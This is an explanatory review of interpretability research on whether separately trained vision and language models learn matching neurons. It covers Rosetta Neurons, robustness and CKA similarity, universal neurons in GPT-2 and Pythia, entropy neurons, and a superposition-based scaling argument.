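Both of these studies compared networks with the same design and task. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight models that varied in design and task. One was an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images. Three learned from unlabelled images (two versions of DINO, and MAE), and one, CLIP, learned from images paired with text. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture.

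Each search used one GAN as a common reference and 1,600 of its images as inputs. A neuron in the GAN counted only if it had a mutual nearest neighbour, under the k = 5 rule, in all five models that don't generate images. Grouping near-duplicates then left about 50 shared concepts for a typical dataset. For pictures of tench, a fish often shown in an angler's hands, these included the angler's head, hand, shirt and skin tone, and the fish.

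Matching neurons were in different positions in different networks. For example, the neuron for the colour red was number 131 in layer 0 of the DINO transformer and number 2,949 in layer 1 of MAE.

Fifty concepts is a small number when a single layer can have thousands of neurons, but the test is demanding because each concept needs a matching neuron in all five models. Some of the dictionaries covered only one category of image, such as one breed of dog, and neurons that match on those images may not match on others. *Rosetta Neurons* does not estimate how many matches would occur by chance.

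The study also used the matched neurons to control a GAN, which provided a kind of evidence that the earlier studies lacked. The method runs a picture through one of the other models and records where each matched neuron is active. An optimiser then adjusts the GAN's latent code, but not its weights, until the partner neurons in the GAN are active in the same places. Given photographs of dogs, a GAN trained only on cats produced cats in the same poses. The method also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with a similar layout. For this to work, the paired neurons must respond to features such as noses, ears and contours in the same places, even on images unlike those used to find the pairs.

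The same technique helped a GAN reconstruct real photographs. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, adding the matched neurons to a standard reconstruction method raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. The two other quality measures also improved slightly. The baseline used no neuron pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the pairs being correct.

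Other edits changed one or two neurons at a time. They searched for a latent code that produced the changed activation, because directly overwriting neurons in large GANs had produced visible flaws. Lowering a neuron's activation this way emptied a glass of beer, reduced the flow of a fountain, or took the food off a plate. The *Rosetta Neurons* appendix adds examples in which trees disappeared and a dog gained a tongue. These edits are weaker evidence of correspondence than the dogs and cats. The other models help to select the neurons, but the edit uses only activations from the GAN, so it shows what the GAN's neuron represents, not whether its partner represents the same thing. It also doesn't show that the neuron alone controls the object, because the search can change many other neurons.

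The method failed on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the noisy picture might determine the result of each step more than any single neuron does. In 2026, however, Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in five diffusion transformers of increasing size with neurons in image models trained on pictures and text.

Another problem, which was harder to remove, was that two matched "tongue" neurons may have been responding to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, both were active where the tongue would normally be.

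### Does resistance to small perturbations make networks alike?

The tongue neurons are an example of the problem that Olah and colleagues illustrated with fur detectors and dog-body detectors. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives a similar example, in which one network has a neuron for cat ears and another has one for cat tails.

He solves this by creating pictures that separate such features, using a method called representation inversion. The method starts with a target picture, say of a cat, and a seed picture from another class, say of a toucan, and adjusts the toucan picture's pixels until the network's activations in the layer before its output are close to those for the cat. If the network recognises cats only by their tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. A second network that relies on ears would respond differently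 to this picture than to the original cat.

Jones and his colleagues used this to compare whole layers, with a score called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A and B be the two layers' activation tables, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. The score is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top of the fraction adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, and the bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's axes leaves the score unchanged, so a high value is evidence of shared information and not of matching neurons.

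For nine designs trained on ImageNet, the average similarity score was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted ones. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), Jones, Springer and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how similar networks of different designs are. But they found an exception in networks trained on pictures with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes, often too small to see, calculated to make a network misclassify a picture. This training makes a network more robust, meaning that it takes a larger change to cause a mistake. The more robust the networks were, the more similar they became, whatever their design. They called this a modified universality hypothesis and suggested that studying one robust network could reveal something about every other network.

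In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently proposed essentially the same measure and found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Two ResNets scored high against each other after ordinary training, as did ResNets and VGG networks after adversarial training.

Part of the effect may have another explanation. An inverted picture made with an ordinary network looks almost identical to its seed. The toucan still looks like a toucan, but changes that people can barely see have moved the network's activations most of the way to "cat". If a second network doesn't respond to those changes, the score will be low, but this may reflect how easily each network can be fooled more than whether they normally use the same features. Pictures made with robust networks contain visible parts of the target, such as a fish's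 fins, which other networks are more likely to recognise.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the hypothesis more broadly. They trained or obtained networks at several levels of robustness and compared only networks at the same level. They used the full ImageNet, a 100-class version of it, and CIFAR-10. They measured the similarity between layers with CKA and three other measures. One of these, the Jaccard score, measures how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours in one network's activations overlap with its ten nearest neighbours in the other's.

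On the full ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose with robustness, so the original finding held and did not depend on using CKA. On the other two datasets, only the Jaccard score rose significantly for ordinary pictures. With inverted pictures, similarity rose on all three datasets.

As robustness increased, however, two networks classified a smaller share of ordinary pictures the same way, which is evidence against robust networks being nearly interchangeable. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but Klabunde and colleagues calculated that differences in accuracy alone would have allowed much more agreement than they found. On inverted pictures, agreement rose with robustness.

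Klabunde and colleagues investigated why the networks' last hidden layers became more alike while their answers became less alike. They first checked whether the networks represented the disputed pictures differently. On the full ImageNet, three of the four measures gave higher similarity for pictures on which the networks disagreed, and the Jaccard score was only slightly lower. They then replaced each network's final classification layer with a new one trained on the same hidden activations. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals but agreed with one another more often, except in pairs that included the small ResNet-18. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the final layer rather than the activations it received.

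The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, that robust networks trained on ImageNet have more similar hidden layers and that robust networks on all three datasets respond more similarly to inverted pictures. It doesn't support treating one robust network as a stand-in for all the others. Because all four measures ignore rotations, neither side has shown whether robustness makes individual neurons match.

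### What 162 vision models have in common

In the largest of these comparisons, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 image models, including convolutional networks and transformers, with a wide range of training data and objectives. They didn't use individual neurons either, because they considered them too fine-grained to compare across so many designs.

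They instead described each model by which pictures it treats as similar. For 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, they took the activations in each model's second-to-last layer and calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. They then approximated each model's table of similarities using 50 lists of numbers, called dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, and two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for food, and another for red things.

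Every dimension is a list of values for the same photographs, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of the other, and scored each match by its squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality is its average score over the 161 other models. Two lists without negative numbers overlap somewhat even when unrelated, so they estimated this overlap by shuffling the photographs and corrected for it. A score near 0 then means chance-level agreement, and a score near 1 means that the dimension reappears almost perfectly in all the other models.

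The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically score only 0.84 against each other, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of what was realistically possible. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions of their own.

Three baselines suggest that training produced the shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues ran the same analysis on random noise, on the raw pixels of the photographs, and on networks with untrained weights, and all three scored near the bottom of the scale. The agreement therefore probably doesn't come from the decomposition itself, which would have raised the score for noise, or from simple properties such as the arrangement of light and dark, which would have raised the score for pixels.

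The researchers also asked people to look at the photographs with the highest values on 1,059 of the dimensions. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. Removing an idiosyncratic dimension typically damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one, so someone who studied only what models have in common would miss much of how each model organises pictures.

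It is less clear why some models have more universal dimensions than others. Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted a model's average score, and Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture. They conclude that no single design choice explains universality. But some of their comparisons are too small to rule out an effect. One compared only ten models trained without labels and found a large difference between two families of training methods, which was not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.065).

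In one set of networks that shared a design and a dataset, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. The variety of the training data may matter as well as the task, since a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

Models can share a dimension without sharing a neuron, because rotating a model's activations changes what each neuron responds to but not the distances between photographs. Mahner and colleagues also note that their decomposition can't recover features stored in superposition, so some dimensions that look specific to one model may hide features that other models share.

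## Do separately trained language models learn the same neurons?

Most neurons in separately trained language models have no close counterpart, at least in the small models that researchers have searched most thoroughly. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They varied only the seed to make matches as likely as possible, so even fewer neurons should recur when the design or data changes too.

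They ran the copies on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in each of the other four. Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so storing all the activations of just two copies would mean storing about 20 trillion numbers. Gurnee and colleagues kept running totals instead. Rearranging the formula for correlation gives, for two neurons with activations x and y over n tokens,

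r = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / √( (Σx² − n·x̄²) · (Σy² − n·ȳ²) )

so it is enough to keep the sums of x, y, x², y² and xy, and to update them as the text goes through.

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation, the margin by which its best matches beat the best random mixtures of neurons, was above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search with GPT-2 small and with Pythia-160M:

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
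|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

For GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues print a share of 1.23% even in the final journal version, but their own counts give 1.27%.

The paper doesn't explain why GPT-2 small differs from Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. Pythia-160M has exactly as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size alone can't explain the difference. GPT-2 medium has the same training data and the same way of encoding word positions as GPT-2 small, so those can't explain it alone either.

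The search covered every layer, but a neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other copy. This suggests that neurons have different functions at different depths. In larger models, a search could save computation by comparing only neighbouring layers.

### How much the low share proves

The 1.27% share depends on the test's threshold. Nandan and colleagues found that lowering the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles the share in GPT-2 small, so many of the neurons that fail the test may have a partial counterpart.

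The test also compares neurons one pair at a time, so it can miss a function that another copy divides between two neurons. Suppose neuron A fires with strength 1 whenever the token "on" appears, which is 2% of the time. In another copy, neuron B1 fires with strength 1 when "on" is a separate word, and neuron B2 does the same when "on" is part of a longer word. If each case accounts for half of the token's appearances, the sum of B1 and B2 matches A perfectly, but A's correlation with either of them is only 0.70. If the best random mixture has a correlation of 0.25 with A, the excess is 0.45 and A doesn't count as universal.

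In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does. The journal version omits this claim and reports only that about 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold. The later wording fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that a randomly chosen neuron in one copy of GPT-2 medium is unlikely to match a single neuron in another copy that behaves almost identically. It doesn't show that the other copy lacks the first neuron's feature, or that neurons without a counterpart are meaningless.

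### What sets universal neurons apart

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than others. Their argument, given in the journal version, is that two networks are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in one neuron by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each neuron responds to a random selection of them. If each neuron responds to one feature, a second network with 98,304 neurons will almost certainly contain a match for any given neuron. If each responds to three, there are about 166 million combinations, and the chance of an exact match is about 0.06%.

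The statistics of universal neurons fit this expectation. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, they tended to have a strongly negative bias, so they fired on fewer tokens. Their values before the nonlinearity also had high skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare, extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons were close to this. A neuron with one low value on 99% of tokens and one high value on the other 1% would have a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. A monosemantic neuron for a rare feature should look more like this second case.

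Universal neurons also tended to have large weights. The models were trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, so a weight usually stays large only if this improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take large weights as a sign that a neuron is important.

Neurons that were active on most tokens were rarely universal. Almost all of the most active ones had incoming and outgoing weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they reduce the signal that activates them. Most were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this among several results they don't fully understand.

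The test itself may cause part of the contrast, because random mixtures may be unusually good matches for neurons that are active on most tokens, which would lower those neurons' excess correlation.

### What universal neurons respond to

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains:

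1 − [ (1 − β)·σ²(no) + β·σ²(yes) ] / σ²(all)

Here β is the share of tokens with the label "yes", and each σ² is the variance of the neuron's activation over the tokens in brackets. Suppose 10% of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 1 in each group. The variance over all tokens is 3.25, so the label explains 1 − 1/3.25, or 69%, of it.

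The most common families were:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or piece of a word | "on" | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters | Not reported separately |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | A comma in the previous token | Mostly layers 4–6 |
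| Position | How far into the text the token is | Activation that depends on the token's place, whatever the word | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic, concept or kind of text | Places in Canada, or medical writing | Not reported |

The unigram neurons are surprising because a language model already has an embedding for every token, which should identify the current token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding is too small to hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that these neurons extend it.

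To find position neurons, they used a method from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) that measures how much information a neuron's activation carries about a token's position. Voita and colleagues had found similar neurons in OPT, a different family of models, so position neurons aren't unique to GPT-2. In the smaller OPT models, sets of neurons indicated ranges of positions, but the larger models handled position less explicitly.

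Semantic neurons were the hardest to test for, because there is no simple rule for deciding whether a token belongs to a medical text. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's source labels and a set of topics they named by hand. They say this leaves many interpretable neurons unclassified. They also developed the tests for neurons that had already passed the threshold, so the families don't show how often an ordinary neuron would have an equally clear explanation.

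Many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates of others in the same copy, including 105 that responded to the special token at the beginning of a text, so fewer distinct functions recur than there are universal neurons. Some apparent duplicates did differ. Several neurons responded to "an", for instance, but they differed in how they reacted to it as a whole word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "gigantism".

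It isn't clear why a model would use several neurons for one job. One possible reason is weight decay. Dividing an outgoing weight equally between two neurons halves its penalty, because 2·(w/2)² = w²/2, although the model then needs two sets of incoming weights. Another possible reason is that each neuron makes slightly different errors, so the group is more accurate than any single neuron. Some duplicates may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

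### What universal neurons do to the output

A neuron's activations show when it fires but not what effect this has, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked at its outgoing weights. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. A neuron adds its vector of outgoing weights, w_out, multiplied by its activation. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the list into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of coming next. The product W_U·w_out therefore estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit, though it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output.

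Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in how neurons change the logits. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a few related tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a group of related tokens, such as all those that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space relative to those that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers fit one of these patterns.

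The patterns also appear at similar depths in different copies. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point, until suppression neurons suddenly became the more common type near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same change. This is a weaker correspondence than a match between two neurons, because the copies could have the same mix of neuron types in each layer without any neuron having an exact counterpart. But it suggests that these models build their predictions in similar stages, first raising the probability of likely tokens and then correcting it.

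Oddly, suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better estimate than any one alone.

Other neurons act on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the special token at the beginning of the text, which contributes very little. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, it contributed 19.4 times less than an average token. If a head raises its weight on this token from 20% to 95%, the weight left for all other tokens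 falls from 80% to 5%, which almost switches the head off.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons whose outgoing weights would increase a head's attention to the first token. They tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, neuron 3594, by deleting its contribution to one head in the next layer. When the neuron had been active, this reduced the head's attention to the first token and strengthened the head's output. They show five more pairs of neurons and heads that interact in this way. These examples are evidence that the mechanism exists, but they all come from one copy of GPT-2 medium, so they don't show whether other copies have matching neurons for it.

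### Entropy neurons

Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer of the same copy, had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron had an indirect effect. Just before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by the standard deviation of its values. A neuron that adds a large amount to the residual stream, in a direction with almost no direct effect on the logits, increases the divisor and so shrinks all the logits.

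For example, suppose the two most likely tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model gives each token a probability proportional to eᶻ, where z is its logit, so the two probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident. Entropy is a measure of this uncertainty, so the researchers called it an entropy neuron.

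When Gurnee and colleagues forced the neuron's activation to higher values, the entropy of the predictions rose sharply while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Twenty random neurons from the last two layers had much smaller effects. Neuron 2882, one layer earlier, had outgoing weights nearly opposite to the first neuron's, with a cosine similarity of −0.886, and increasing its activation made the model more confident. GPT-2 small contained a similar pair. But forcing a neuron to an unusual value doesn't show what it does in normal use, and the researchers saw some cases in which a higher activation reduced entropy.

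In 2024, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studying six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. To measure how much of each neuron's effect came from layer normalisation, they replaced its activation with its average value and recorded how much the prediction error changed, then repeated this with the divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

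Stolfo and colleagues also explained how a neuron can have large weights without directly affecting the logits. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix turns a list of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. They used singular value decomposition to break this matrix into separate input directions and find how strongly it amplifies each one. For about the last dozen directions, the amplification was close to zero. The six entropy neurons wrote almost entirely to these directions, so they could change the size of the residual stream with little direct effect on the logits.

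Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which is good evidence that the mechanism recurs in models of different design and size. But they identified the neurons from their weights and their effects on the output, and did not correlate activations between models. So the entropy neurons in two models may have the same kind of effect on the output but activate on different text.

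Their other experiments address the doubt about normal use. In one text, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". Neuron 2378 in the last layer was active at that point and reduced the loss. Across many examples, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confident and wrong.

Neuron 2378 had a particularly strong effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. On the second reading, the model can copy from the first and becomes very confident. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first reading, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. They traced part of the neuron's activity to induction heads, which are attention heads that detect repetition. When they effectively switched off three of these heads, the neuron's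 activation fell almost to its level during the first reading.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second type of neuron that affects confidence, which they called token frequency neurons. These move a model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in ordinary text, which is a sensible guess when the context helps little. One such neuron in Pythia-410M moves the predictions closer to these frequencies by making common tokens less likely. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. They found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B too.

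### When universal neurons appear during training

Nandan and colleagues also tracked universal neurons in their five copies of GPT-2 small during training. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74%, 5.56% and 5.71% at three successive checkpoints, the last of which came three quarters of the way through training. Most of the universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first of these checkpoints.

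More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and they were most stable in the early and deep layers. If the set of universal neurons were redrawn at random each time, only about 5% would remain. A neuron keeps its index throughout a training run, so following it between checkpoints requires no search. A neuron counts as still universal if it has a close counterpart in the other copies, so it could have changed what it responds to if its counterparts had changed in the same way, though that seems unlikely for most of these neurons.

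The 5.71% figure isn't directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, because judging each pair of copies separately can give a different result from averaging over them. Suppose a neuron's excess correlations with four other copies are 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25. It counts as universal in two of the four pairs, but its average is 0.475, so it fails Gurnee and colleagues' test. With values of 0.75, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.40, it passes on average but fails in two pairs. The difference between the percentages therefore isn't evidence that universal neurons become less common late in training.

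Nandan and colleagues also set the activations of universal neurons to zero and found a significant effect on the model's cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the correct next token. This suggests that the model uses these neurons, but testing whether it uses them more than others requires a suitable control group. A copy of GPT-2 small has about 2,100 universal neurons (5.71%) and 34,800 others, so comparing the effects of removing each whole group would be misleading. Even with equal numbers, universal neurons tend to have larger weights, and removing neurons with large weights should do more damage whether or not they have counterparts. A fair control group would have the same number of neurons in each layer, with weights of similar size.

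Setting disabled neurons to zero also affects the results. Pochinkov (2024) compared several ways of disabling neurons and proposed setting each one to its most common activation instead. A universal neuron's activation is usually close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little except when the neuron fires. Other neurons may be partly active most of the time, and setting them to zero would then remove a contribution that later layers normally receive. This would make universal neurons look less important by comparison, though their larger weights would have the opposite effect.

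### Evidence from larger models and other measures

The copies of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied have only about 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models people now use. Dravid and colleagues found matching neurons in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but they compared different model families, not copies of one model trained from different random seeds. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment at that size would require training the same large model several times, which is expensive.

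In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, the order of the training data, or the part of the data used. They compared the versions' outputs, not their neurons, and found that the next-token probabilities differed but became more alike as training went on.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers could use these models to measure how much the share of universal neurons varies between seeds, and to check whether GPT-2 small is an exception. The largest model is only about the size of GPT-2 medium, however, so they can't show what happens in much larger models.

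Some evidence suggests that separately trained small models are more alike in their large-scale structure than in their individual neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small models trained from different seeds. It maps tokens by how each model's components respond to small changes in the data, placing tokens with similar effects close together. All four maps had the same overall shape, with particular kinds of token clustered towards the same ends. They also all had a "spacing fin", a separate region of spaces and similar tokens. But the fin formed differently across seeds, and in only two of the models did a group of tokens break away from the main body of the map during training.

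## Why do only some neurons recur, and does model size change the share?

Larger models have more neurons with a counterpart in another model, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid and colleagues found this in language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and image models with roughly 80 million to 5 billion. They paired neurons that were mutual nearest neighbours and called them Rosetta neurons, a name taken from the 2023 search across eight image models.

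The language models came from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. Each language comparison used two or three models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. Each image comparison paired a diffusion transformer with one or two models that analyse pictures instead of generating them.

In both cases, the number of Rosetta neurons, R, grew roughly as a power of the number of neurons, N:

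R = c·N^α

where c is a constant and the exponent α was about 0.5 to 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6, or about four, times as many matches. The matched share therefore falls to about 40% of what it was. With α = 0.5 it falls to 32%, and with α = 0.7 to 50%.

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. To separate the two, Dravid and colleagues compared two Pythia models with different random seeds at each of five sizes, keeping the data and the amount of training the same:

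| Model | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of neurons rises 32-fold and the number of matches tenfold, which gives a fitted exponent of 0.68. The exponent settled near this value after about 50 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. After 2 billion tokens, the largest models had 9,770 matches, nearly twice as many as at the end, possibly because models at this stage have mostly learned simple statistics that any language model would learn, such as which words are common.

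The number of matches did not grow this way in untrained networks or with shuffled inputs, so a larger pool of candidates doesn't produce the power law by itself.

Using a different model family reduced the number of matches surprisingly little. Pythia-160M had 2,672 Rosetta neurons when matched with a GPT-2 model of the same width and depth, 15% fewer than when matched with another Pythia-160M.

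The image model DINOv3 was an exception, because its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Its training keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how the model distributes features among neurons.

### Why mixtures differ between networks

Dravid and colleagues base their proposed explanation on superposition. Two networks may each have a neuron for the same important feature, but when other features have to share neurons, nothing requires both networks to combine them in the same way.

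Suppose a neuron in one network responds equally to cats, cars and commas, and the most similar neuron in another network responds equally to cats, French and brackets. If these features vary independently and by the same amount, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.33, because they share one of their three features. Two neurons that respond only to cats would have a correlation of 1.

For the general case, Dravid and colleagues define an isolation score, s, for each feature. It is the variance that the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. If the scores in two networks are s and s′, and everything else is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

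r = 1 / √( (1 + 1/s)·(1 + 1/s′) )

The correlation is 0.9 when both scores are 9, 0.5 when both are 1, and 0.2 when both are 0.25. A neuron dominated by one feature therefore recurs recognisably, even if that feature doesn't account for all of its activity.

Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes as a hypothesis in large language models. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates another possibility. A layer may have room for two separate features, but if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Mixing may also be an accident of training. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues that attributes it to factors such as regularization and noise, and *Spectral Superposition*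 (2026) describes an argument that it can arise even when there are enough neurons. In all these cases, the mixtures could differ between networks. Only the next step, which explains why the matched share depends on size, requires a shortage of neurons.

### From a limited budget to a power law

Scherlis and colleagues had already treated feature representation as a problem of dividing limited capacity. In their toy model, the best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each, makes less important ones share dimensions, and ignores the least important. Elhage and colleagues saw a similar division in a toy network with 100 features and 40 neurons, where the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

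Dravid and colleagues use this idea to make a prediction about model size. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. If β = 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. They also assume that there are always more features than neurons.

They then take the benefit of isolating feature r to be

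r^(−β)·log(1 + s_r)

The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. Raising the isolation score s from 0 to 1 increases log(1 + s) by 0.69, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10, because the measurement is already good.

The network can't isolate everything. Dravid and colleagues assume that the total variance of the activations is at most proportional to the number of neurons, N, and that every neuron has some minimum amount of noise. The isolation scores therefore can't add up to more than κN, where κ is a constant.

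The best allocation makes a little more isolation equally valuable for every feature that receives any. Otherwise, the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. Since the derivative of log(1 + s) is 1/(1 + s), this means that

r^(−β) / (1 + s_r) = λ

for some constant λ. Let r₀ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Setting s = 0 there gives λ = r₀^(−β), so

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

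for features ranked above r₀, and zero for the rest.

We can find how r₀ depends on N by adding up the scores, which gives r₀^β·(1 + 2^(−β) + 3^(−β) + … + r₀^(−β)) − r₀. Because β is above 1, the series in brackets approaches a constant as r₀ grows, so the total grows as r₀^β. The total must equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If a feature needs a score of at least τ for its neuron to be recognisable in another network, the last feature to qualify has rank r₀·(1 + τ)^(−1/β). This is a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of matched neurons also grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N.

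Take β = 2 and τ = 3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, and compare a network where r₀ = 10 with one where r₀ = 20:

| Feature rank | Isolation, smaller network | Isolation, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 2 | 24 | 99 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Five features qualify in the smaller network and ten in the larger. But the scores add up to about 145 in the first and 618 in the second, so the larger network needs more than four times as many neurons to get twice as many matches. Much of the increase goes to features that were already well isolated. Dravid and colleagues therefore also predict a "Neuron Polarization Effect", in which matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the other neurons become more crowded.

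The reasoning was checked on artificial activations for pairs of networks, with the predicted isolation scores built in. The matching procedure recovered exponents close to 1/β. This confirms that the procedure can detect such a pattern, but not that training produces those scores.

### Are matched neurons more selective in larger models?

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by comparing each neuron's outgoing weights with the unembedding vector of every token. If a neuron directly affects only a few tokens, a few of these similarities are extreme, so their distribution has high excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution). In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same trend.

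For image models, they had GPT-5.4 judge each neuron's top 20 pictures. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 found a single visual feature for a rising share of Rosetta neurons and a falling share of the others. A third measure, the kurtosis of the values before the nonlinearity, gave similar results in language and image models.

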